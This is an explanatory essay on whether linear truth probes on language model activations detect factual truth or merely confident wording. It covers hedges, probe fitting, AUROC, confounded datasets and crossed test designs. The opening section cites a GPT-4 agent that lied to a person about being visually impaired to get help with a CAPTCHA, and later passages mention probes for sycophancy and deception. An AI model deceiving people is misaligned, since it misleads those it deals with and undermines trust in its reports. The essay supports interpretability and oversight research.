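# Do Truth Probes Read Truth or Tone? Separating Confident Wording from Factual Truth in Language Model Representations

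## What is the difference between a true sentence and a confident one, and what does a truth probe read?

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model, as it processes a statement, to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers want such a tool because a model's output is unreliable in some of the most important cases. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe an agent built on GPT-4 that told a person it was visually impaired to get help with a CAPTCHA, after noting in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot. A probe that detected truth might flag a statement like that. But true and false text can also differ in tone, such as how confident or formal it sounds, and a classifier may detect the tone instead.

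Here are four answers to the question of which city is the capital of Australia:

- "Canberra is the capital of Australia."
- "I think it might be Canberra."
- "It is definitely Sydney."
- "Perhaps it is Sydney."

Two of the four answers name the right city, and the other two name the wrong one. How confident an answer sounds is a separate matter. Two are worded firmly and two are hedged, but the most emphatic answer is wrong and one of the hedged answers is right.

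### Content, force and colouring

The philosophical vocabulary for this distinction goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. In an 1897 fragment, which *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic* reproduces in translation, Frege observed that a declarative sentence usually combines a thought, which can be true or false, with the assertion that the thought is true. Someone who inwardly recognises a thought as true makes a judgement, and someone who communicates that recognition makes an assertion.

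Frege used the term assertoric force for what assertion adds to a sentence's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) describes how J. L. Austin widened this idea into a general notion of illocutionary force, the feature that makes one utterance a question and another a warning or an order. Content can occur without force. The entry gives the example of a person who utters "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" for its poetic quality and asserts nothing about a curfew. Adding the word "true" does not supply the force either. On Frege's view, "It is true that 2 is prime" has the same content as "2 is prime", and an actor could utter either without asserting it.

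Frege used the term "colouring" for whatever belongs to the content of a sentence besides the thought it expresses. "This cur howled the whole night" and "This dog howled the whole night" express the same thought, but only the first conveys contempt for the animal. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, points to Frege's remark that a sentence often has a third component, beyond thought and assertion, which the assertion does not cover. For example, replacing "and" with "but" adds a hint of contrast without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true.

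The philosopher Michael Dummett used "tone" as his English term for Frege's colouring. Researchers on probes need *assertoric tone* to mean how strongly a text presents its content as true, which is closer to Frege's force than to his colouring. Colouring still matters to them, because a formal or earnest register can correlate with truth in a collection of texts without making anything in it true.

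Several kinds of wording set the tone. A hedge weakens the speaker's commitment, as in "I think it's Canberra", and a booster strengthens it, as in "Undoubtedly it's Canberra". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) collects fifty such expressions and sorts them using the linguistic literature. It separates hedges like "I think" from approximators like "about" or "somewhat", which make the content itself less precise. Someone who says a flight takes about three hours may be entirely sure of it. The paper also singles out factive verbs like "realize". "We realize it's Canberra" takes the answer for granted more than it asserts it.

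Source markers indicate where information came from, and they can either support a claim or hedge it. Naming an encyclopedia, as in "Wikipedia says it's Canberra", lends support. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) treats "reportedly" as a hedge because it points to a kind of evidence that people usually regard as unreliable.

Formality is mostly colouring, since "deceased" and "dead" apply to the same people. Markers of sincerity are harder to classify. In "Frankly, Jane left the party", the adverb signals directness, but Benton and van Elswyk note that it doesn't change how committed the speaker is to Jane's having left. Insincerity may leave no mark at all. A speaker who says ironically that Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy means the opposite, and the hearer can tell only from background knowledge.

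A word count can miss confidence that no particular word marks. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses two short word lists, one of hedges ("might", "perhaps", "seem") and one of boosters ("clearly", "definitely"). It drops any match with a negation in the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster. This method takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it can't detect the confidence of "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a firm statement that contains no booster.

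Philosophers disagree about how firm a commitment a plain assertion expresses. Benton and van Elswyk think there is a strong case that it requires knowledge. They point out that "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds paradoxical, while "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" is fine. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, argue that plain assertion requires only belief, and that belief requires only a fairly low level of confidence. On either view, an unmarked sentence already has a tone, so a researcher who treats it as a neutral baseline is making an assumption.

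### When a hedge changes the claim

So far, the speaker's commitment has varied while the thought stayed fixed. But a hedging word can also be part of the thought. Benton and van Elswyk show this with "Jane probably left the party". If the question was "Who probably left the party?", the answer is a claim about a probability, and a critic can reject it by saying that Jane is very unlikely to have left. If the question was "Who left the party?", the answer weakly puts forward the claim that Jane left, and the apt objection is that Jack left instead.

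"Perhaps it is Sydney" has the same two readings. It can be a weak assertion that Sydney is the capital, in which case it is false, or it can be a weaker claim with its own truth conditions. *Weak Assertion* (Incurvati and Schlöder, 2019) describes the orthodox account, on which "might *p*" is true when *p* is compatible with a body of knowledge that the context picks out. On this account, "It might be Sydney" is true relative to the knowledge of a tourist who has never looked into the matter, but false if the relevant knowledge includes the contents of an atlas.

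Incurvati and Schlöder argue that "might" changes the content of a sentence, while "perhaps" changes its force. Their evidence is how the two words behave inside larger constructions. "If it might be raining, I'd better take an umbrella" is good English, but "If perhaps it is raining, I'd better take an umbrella" is not. Likewise, "Suppose it might be raining" is acceptable, but "Suppose perhaps it is raining" sounds odd. Questions show a similar difference. The natural way to agree with "Is it perhaps resin?" is "Yes, it is", whereas the natural way to agree with "Might it be resin?" is "Yes, it might be". They conclude that a speaker who says "Perhaps *p*" performs a separate act, weak assertion, which keeps *not p* from becoming common ground in the conversation.

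The proposal does not help anyone who has to label isolated sentences, and the statements in a probe's training data are usually isolated. Incurvati and Schlöder hold that "Perhaps it is raining" and "It might be raining" are interchangeable when they stand alone.

There is, though, a useful asymmetry. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a true statement is compatible with everything that anyone knows. "It might be Canberra" is therefore true on both readings. Hedging a false statement is different, since it can turn a falsehood into a truth. Suppose a probe scores "Perhaps it is Sydney" above "It is Sydney". It may be following tone, or it may be correctly registering a weaker claim. Suppose instead that it scores "Perhaps it is Canberra" below "It is Canberra". Then the weaker claim offers no excuse, because that claim is true as well. (The argument works for "might" and "perhaps". It fails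 for "probably", since a true statement can be improbable on the evidence at hand.)

### Four quantities that come apart

When a language model answers a question, four things need to be kept separate. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia with "It is definitely Sydney", and a researcher then examines the answer in four ways.

| Quantity | How to find it out | Imagined result |
|---|---|---|
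| Truth in the world | Look in an atlas | False |
| The model's internal uncertainty | Ask the question 20 more times and count the answers that contradict Sydney | 9 of 20 contradict it |
| The model's stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | "90%" |
| The tone of the text | Judge the wording alone | Very firm |

Marks and Tegmark define truth narrowly, as the factuality of a declarative statement. This excludes, for example, compliance with instructions: a model told to answer incorrectly complies when it places Paris in Egypt, but its statement is false. It also excludes dishonest opinions, such as "I like that plan" from someone who does not. They concede that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed".

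The table's method for measuring internal uncertainty follows Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They sampled 20 more answers to each question, used a second model to check which ones contradicted the original answer, and defined confidence as one minus the share that did. In the imagined case, this gives 0.55. The method doesn't check answers against the facts, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.

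Yona and colleagues compared this internal confidence with how decisive the answers sounded to a reader. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models of that time answered decisively whether or not their samples agreed. Those models are now old. One could also object that the comparison was unfair, because a model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently, so that a reader who learned its usage could work out how uncertain it was.

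Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested that possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each marker, they averaged a model's internal confidence over the sentences where it used the marker, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The confidence associated with a marker was somewhat consistent within a task but shifted between tasks. Within a task, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Between tasks, it was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

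Liu and Cohan found that most models keep their markers in roughly the same order of confidence from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and it also fell for most of the other models.

A model's tone is too loosely connected to its internal uncertainty to be a reliable measure of it, but the two are correlated enough that a probe that tracks one will often appear to track the other.

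### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is called the activation, and it is the probe's only input.

A researcher first has to choose which layer and token to probe. To do this, Marks and Tegmark ran the same model on two prompts. The last statement was "The city of Toronto is in Canada" in one prompt and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in the other. They copied single activations from the true run into the false one and checked whether the model became more likely to answer TRUE. Copying had an effect at the name of the city, as expected, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It also had an effect at the last word of the statement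 and the full stop after it. Since the full stop has little meaning of its own, Marks and Tegmark took these activations to hold information about the whole statement. They therefore read the full stop at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the activation and *θ* the list of weights, the score is the dot product *θ* · *x*, which a logistic function can convert to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, called the truth direction, and the score measures how far along it a statement's activation lies.

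There are several ways to find *θ*. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step until the scores fit the labels. The difference-in-means method needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements to get *μ*⁺, averages those of the false statements to get *μ*⁻, and subtracts:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

The result is an arrow from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones. Any linearly represented property that is more common in one group than the other will also affect the arrow's direction, even if it is unrelated to truth.

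Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference in means to logistic regression because of how the two methods handle other features, such as tone. Suppose the model represents such a feature along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, and the feature varies independently of truth in the data. The difference in means still points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from it to cancel the interference, which gives a better dividing line between true and false statements but no longer shows where the model represents truth.

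Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold above which an item counts as true.

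The four answers about Australia, two right and two wrong, give four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A probe that reads only truth ranks the right answer higher in every pair, for an AUROC of 1. Suppose "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "It is definitely Sydney" are equally firm, and the two hedged answers are equally weak. A probe that reads only tone then correctly ranks the plain Canberra sentence above "Perhaps it is Sydney", but wrongly ranks "I think it might be Canberra" below "It is definitely Sydney". The other two pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the test set had held only the plain Canberra sentence and "Perhaps it is Sydney", the same probe would have scored 1, and with only the other two answers it would have scored 0. A high AUROC may therefore depend as much on the test items as on the probe.

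A good score also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as the next word. They then added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

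In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from logistic regression on the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with about equal accuracy. A direction that classifies statements well can therefore be rather poor at changing what the model does.

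Each of these procedures trains the probe only on activations and labels that record whether each statement is true. The activations may also contain information about how uncertain the model's answer is, how much confidence the model would report if asked, and how firmly the text is worded. It is therefore unclear whether the probe picks up truth or one of these other three quantities.

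## Why would a probe trained on truth pick up tone?

A truth probe can pick up tone if the true and false statements in its training data differ in tone and the model's activations encode that difference. Both truth and tone then help the probe fit the labels, and nothing in the training procedure prevents it from using tone.

### How closely tone follows truth

Language models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones, but not by much. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models how sure they were. Two raters graded the answers and classed their wording as hedged ("I think", "might"),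 assertive ("definitely"), or in between, which included plain statements.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Yet wording separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, because hedges are rare. In about 70% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, both are hedged or neither is, so hedging can't rank them. Only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer in about 8%. By these figures, the correlation between being right and being unhedged is about 0.18.

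A model asked to name the tribe of "this chief" has to guess who the chief is, but missing details like this barely changed how often the models hedged. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance.

This study codes tone fairly roughly. The middle level includes words like "likely" and "generally", which a linguist would usually count as hedges, so some of the 75.3% of wrong answers counted as having no hedge were not firmly worded. The raters agreed only moderately at first, then reached perfect agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

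Confident wording is more closely linked to being right when the set-up calls for the model to say what it knows. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system in which a model's answer includes an "as far as I know" claim. It reports that a Qwen model's claims were right 79.9% of the time when the wording was confident, 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". Among claims with one of these markers, that works out to a correlation of about 0.42 between confident wording and being right. For a Llama model, it was about 0.27. But two thirds of the Qwen model's answers had no marker, and 58.7% of those were right.

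Older models show a similar gap. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prompted nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models to signal their certainty when answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Answers with a booster were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge.

In some datasets, hedged wording is associated with truth instead. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with a true and a false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. Without seeing the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.715. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, the true answers contain slightly more hedging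 than the false ones. A probe trained on these answers could therefore learn to score hedged text as more likely to be true.

Hedging is a small part of the problem in TruthfulQA, though. Removing it from the six features lowers the AUROC only to 0.707, while removing the count of negations lowers it to 0.641. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, which makes sense because the right response to a misconception is often "No". In HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and hallucinated answers, length is the main clue. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973.

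Another study of style is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, trained a classifier on 220 stylistic features of GPT-3's answers and got 75.6% accuracy on TruthfulQA. But about 77% of those answers were untruthful, so a classifier that labelled every answer untruthful would have done just as well. When they trained on TruthfulQA and tested on elementary science questions, or the reverse, accuracy fell to about 25%. That could mean that the stylistic signs of truth differ between datasets, but it could also mean that the classifier mostly repeated the commonest label in its training data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it often leaned towards a single label. (AUROC avoids this trap, since a probe that gives everything the same score gets 0.5.)

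The link between tone and truth can change even when the questions stay the same. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Depending on the model and the role, the results ranged from a perfect match, with boosters on right answers and hedges on wrong ones, to the reverse. The confound in a set of model answers may therefore depend on the system prompt used to collect them.

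### Where models get their habits of tone

Part of the reason is the text that models train on. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou and colleagues added fifty expressions, such as "I think it's", one at a time to trivia prompts for a GPT model to complete. The choice of expression could change accuracy on the same questions by more than 80 percentage points. GPT-3 named capital cities correctly only 14% of the time after "We realize it's", but every time after many of the other expressions. On a set of general trivia questions, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

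Across four sets of questions, GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% after hedges and 40% after boosters and other expressions of certainty. Factive verbs like "realize" caused much of the difference. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after boosters on the general trivia questions.

To look for an explanation, they counted such expressions in text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, within the Pile, a large language model training dataset. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who give help often hedge out of politeness. A model trained on such text could learn to associate hedging with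 the part of the page where the solution appears. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away.

Developers then change these habits when they turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues found that base models used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. They also tested a public reward model on responses about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, responses with boosters 0.82, and responses with hedges −1.86.

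The human preferences used to train such reward models were less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The annotators apparently had a mild dislike of uncertain answers but weren't looking for emphatic ones.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. Each answer was introduced with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the answer was wrong, all five models tended to score the direct version higher, although the hedged version was more honest. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%.

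Fein and colleagues then computed the difference between the mean activations for the hedged and direct versions. Removing that direction from the activations reduced the bias in every model. This bears on the second condition for a confound because it shows that a linear probe could detect tone in the activations. The evidence comes from reward models, which are language models with an added output for a score, so ordinary chat models may differ.

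Training on example conversations, another stage of post-training, may have the same effect. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in four public datasets for this stage and found more boosters than hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. But in three of the four datasets, most markers were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance may be smaller or larger than the count suggests.

Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to its answers as well as their wording. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers whose words the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95, whatever their tone, were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Disagreement among repeated samples, a standard measure of internal uncertainty, separated right from wrong answers with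 an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models but only 0.51 in the post-trained ones. An unhedged falsehood from a chat model may therefore come with very little internal uncertainty, so a researcher can't assume that a base model's answers give a probe the same mixture of signals as a chat model's.

### How the correlation enters the probe

A small calculation shows how a correlation in the data ends up in the probe. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real activations are messier. Suppose that a statement produces the activation

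*h* = *y* · *t* + *s* · *c* + noise

The vector *t* is the model's direction for truth, and *y* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The vector *c* is its direction for confident tone, and *s* is +1 for a confident statement and −1 for a hedged one. The noise has variance σ² in every direction. Assume that *t* and *c* are at right angles, so that the model represents truth and tone separately, and that half the statements are true and half are confident. The correlation between *y* and *s* is ρ. If ρ is 0.5, three quarters of the true statements are confident and three quarters of the false ones are hedged.

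Start with the difference in means. Among the true statements, *y* is always +1, *s* averages ρ and the noise averages out, so the mean activation is *t* + ρ*c*. Among the false statements it is −*t* − ρ*c*. Subtracting one from the other gives 2(*t* + ρ*c*), which points in the direction

*t* + ρ*c*

The probe has taken in tone in proportion to its correlation with truth, even though the model keeps the two apart.

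Marks and Tegmark also describe a corrected version of this probe, which statisticians know as linear discriminant analysis. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much statements with the same truth label vary in each direction. The effect is to give less weight to directions in which statements vary a lot for reasons other than truth. In the illustration, noise contributes σ² to the variance in every direction, and tone adds (1 − ρ²)|*c*|² along *c*. After rescaling, the corrected probe points in the direction

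*t* + *kc*, where *k* = ρσ² / (σ² + (1 − ρ²)|*c*|²)

The corrected probe is a reasonable stand-in for logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods give the same direction with unlimited data, assuming equal covariance. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) treats the two directions as nearly proportional when the classes are balanced and well separated, and predicts a larger mismatch on harder tasks.

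Now put in numbers. Let |*t*|² = 1, |*c*|² = 4, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so the tone signal is twice as long as the truth signal. Then *k* = 0.5 / (1 + 0.75 × 4) = 0.125. A confident falsehood has *y* = −1 and *s* = +1. On the difference-in-means probe it scores −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1, and on the corrected probe it scores −1 + 0.125 × 4 = −0.5. With the cut-off at zero, the difference-in-means probe classifies it as true and the corrected probe classifies it as false. The average scores for all four kinds of statement are:

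| Statement | Difference in means | Corrected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and true | +3 | +1.5 |
| Hedged and true | −1 | +0.5 |
| Confident and false | +1 | −0.5 |
| Hedged and false | −3 | −1.5 |

The difference-in-means probe scores the false answer "It is definitely Sydney" higher than the true answer "I think it might be Canberra". The corrected probe scores the true answer higher, but it still scores each confident statement higher than a hedged one with the same truth value.

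Marks and Tegmark's argument for the difference in means concerns a different case, where a feature varies independently of truth but its direction overlaps with the truth direction. In this illustration, the directions don't overlap but the features are correlated in the data, and the difference in means can't correct for that correlation. Which method is safer depends on which problem a dataset has, and a real dataset may well have both.

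The strength of the tone signal matters as much as the correlation, so even a weak correlation between tone and truth can mislead a probe when the model represents tone strongly. With these numbers, the difference-in-means probe classifies the average confident falsehood as true when ρ is above 0.25, and the corrected probe does so above about 0.72. The correlation of 0.18 in the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected is below both thresholds. But if the tone signal were about 2.4 times as long as the truth signal, instead of twice as long, 0.18 would be enough to mislead the difference-in-means probe. The comparison with those answers is rough, because far fewer than half of them contained a hedge.

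At ρ = 0, both probes point along *t*, so tone does not affect their scores. At ρ = 1, every true statement in the training data is confident and every false one is hedged. The correction cannot help here because tone never varies among statements with the same label. Both probes point along *t* + *c* and give a confident falsehood a score of +3. No linear method can separate truth from tone using such data, because *y* and *s* are always equal and the activations show only the sum of their effects. HaluEval QA is close to this case, but with length instead of tone.

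A researcher might hope to catch the problem by testing the probe on new statements. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution, and compare both probes with an ideal one that reads only *t*. All three use the numbers above, with ρ = 0.5 in training:

| Probe | Accuracy when test data have ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 80% | 61% | 43% |
| Corrected probe | 87% | 81% | 75% |
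| Truth direction only | 84% | 84% | 84% |

On test data that resemble the training data, the corrected probe is more accurate than the one that reads only truth, because it also uses tone, which is evidence of truth in those data. A researcher who chose between the probes by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the corrected one, and would discover that it partly reads tone only when the correlation between tone and truth changed.

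The 80% in the first row isn't a warning sign either, because a probe that ignored tone would also score 80% if the model's truth signal were a little weaker, with a length of 0.83 instead of 1. How the probe handles a confident falsehood depends on how strongly the model represents tone, how closely tone follows truth in the training data, and how much the fitting method lets the probe use tone. Accuracy on data similar to the training data doesn't measure any of these.

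## How can a test tell whether a probe follows tone or truth?

To find out which property a probe follows, a researcher can test it on statements in which tone no longer predicts truth. The most direct way is a crossed design, which combines every value of one property with every value of the other. Each proposition gets a true and a false version, and each version gets a confident, a neutral and a hedged wording:

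| Wording | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Canberra is definitely the capital of Australia. | Sydney is definitely the capital of Australia. |
| Neutral | Canberra is currently the capital of Australia. | Sydney is currently the capital of Australia. |
| Hedged | Canberra is perhaps the capital of Australia. | Sydney is perhaps the capital of Australia. |

All six sentences have seven words and the same topic, so neither length nor subject gives the answer away. Without "currently", the neutral sentences would be shorter than the rest. (It isn't a perfect filler, since it hints that the capital might change.)

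The names need balancing too. If Canberra appeared only in true sentences, a probe could score well by detecting the name. Adding sentences about Australia's largest city, where Sydney is the right answer and Canberra is a wrong one, solves this. Using several markers of each kind also helps, because an effect of "perhaps" might be specific to that word. The test should also use facts the model has learned, since a probe can't detect truth that the activations don't contain.

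The researcher trains the probe on ordinary data and keeps the crossed set for testing. Training on the crossed set could give a better probe, but it wouldn't show what the original one had learned. The same logic applies to other confounds, such as how likely a sentence is or whether it complies with an instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses these confounds under the name "perfect aliasing".

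Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, made tone variants of this kind to study human readers. Each of 800 participants read one AI-generated explanation of a moral judgement. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned each explanation a tone, regardless of its error, and changed a few words to produce it. Hedged versions used words like "might", "perhaps" and "seems", and confident versions used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt".

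They then checked the edits. Lengths differed between tones by an average of 1.5 tokens, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedged versions contained more markers of uncertainty, confident versions contained more boosters, and neutral versions fell in between.

These checks are a sensible minimum, but they leave two gaps. First, the neutral versions used words like "likely", which is itself a mild hedge. Second, a hedge can change the claim, and measuring length and counting markers would not detect this. A fuller check would ask raters whether the variants still make the same claim.

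Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These rates appear to include explanations without errors, where reporting one is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people miss errors, or made them less willing to report any. The effect was strongest for missing steps, so people probably did miss some real errors. Separating these two effects requires comparing results for every combination of tone and error, and testing a probe likewise requires every combination of tone and truth.

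### A worked example

Leave out the neutral wording for simplicity, and suppose that a probe gives these average scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| False | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The truth effect is the average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones, weighting both tones equally. Here that is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The tone effect is the average score of the confident statements minus that of the hedged ones, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Tone therefore affects this probe's scores more than truth does.

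Suppose also that every statement scores exactly the average for its cell, and that the probe calls a statement true when it scores above 0.5. It then gets confident truths and hedged falsehoods right, and hedged truths and confident falsehoods wrong. Its accuracy depends entirely on the mix of statements in the test:

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tone matches truth in nine items out of ten | 90% | 0.99 |
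| Balanced | 50% | 0.75 |
| Mismatched items only | 0% | 0 |

This probe separates true from false statements within each tone, even though its overall accuracy is 50%. It scores every true confident statement above every false confident one, and does the same for hedged statements. Its AUROC within each tone is therefore 1, while a probe that read only tone would get 0.5. Comparing statements within one tone shows whether the probe has information about truth, and comparing them across tones shows whether tone can outweigh that information. The probe would be perfectly accurate with a threshold of 0.75 for confident statements and 0.25 for hedged ones, but this requires some other way of recognising the tone.

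Averages can also hide an effect of tone. For a second probe, hedging might lower the score of true statements from 0.95 to 0.60 and raise that of false statements from 0.05 to 0.40. Confident and hedged statements would both average 0.50, so the average effect of tone would be zero even though hedging moved every score by 0.35. Statisticians call this an interaction between tone and truth. It may be desirable if the score is meant to reflect how much the text commits to its claim. A report on a probe should therefore give the score for each combination of tone and truth.

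Namjoo and colleagues built a test set of only mismatched items. It has 131 pairs of answers about common misconceptions, with the style of TruthfulQA's answers reversed. The true answers are short, bare assertions, while the false ones are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge. A classifier they had trained on the surface features of TruthfulQA's answers picked the wrong answer in all 131 pairs.

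They also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, again using TruthfulQA. Accuracy on the mismatched pairs ranged from 26.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 63.4% for a model built on Gemma 2, where chance is 50%. The Llama classifier scored 63.4% on a separate set of naturally worded pairs. Removing the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the surface cues from its training data raised its accuracy on the mismatched pairs to 45.0% and barely changed its accuracy on the natural ones.

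For Llama, surface features outweighed truth in most of the mismatched pairs. It is unclear how much hedging contributed, because negation and length changed along with it. The classifier also used an average over all the tokens at the last layer, whereas truth probes often use a single token at a middle layer and might do better.

The pairs were hard to make. In an early batch, adding negations sometimes turned the false answer into a true one. The researchers rewrote their instructions, then asked another model whether each restyled false answer still made the same claim as its plain version. It flagged 40 of 111 pairs, which the researchers kept after checking by hand that the true and false labels were right. Correct labels are enough for measuring accuracy, but in a crossed design, a researcher could mistake the effect of a changed claim for an effect of tone.

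### Text-only baselines

A researcher can also test the dataset before testing any probe, using a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that receives features of the text but no activations. If the features describe only style and the classifier still predicts the labels, then style and truth are confounded in the dataset, and a probe's high score on it is weak evidence that the probe follows truth. The probe could be using style instead, though the baseline can't show whether it does.

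In 2023, Lee and colleagues presented such a result as a promising step towards detecting untruthful text, rather than as a warning. Their classifier judged GPT-3's answers by style and was 75.6% accurate, but always guessing "untruthful" would have done as well. The stylistic feature most closely related to truth, a measure of how varied the adjectives were, had a correlation of only 0.114. A text-only baseline therefore needs its own comparison with always guessing the most common label.

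Careful matching by hand doesn't remove the need for a baseline. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) described a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of the benchmark with the questions hidden. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that they kept the wrong answers similar to the right ones in format and length where possible. Namjoo and colleagues still found their surface cues in this version.

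Another common baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares it with probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On responses from a Gemma model, the word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. On responses from a Llama model, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. Most of the Gemma probe's performance may therefore come from wording.

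*The Point of No Return* (2026) reports the opposite result for predicting the point in a model's reasoning where it commits to deceiving someone. TF-IDF classifiers stayed near chance while activations carried a useful signal, so word choice probably doesn't explain that signal.

Word counts reflect both style and content, so a classifier that uses them can score high without relying on tone. In the crossed set about Australian cities, a linear classifier using single words should score at chance because every word appears equally often in true and false sentences. Whether "Canberra" makes a sentence true depends on the other words in it.

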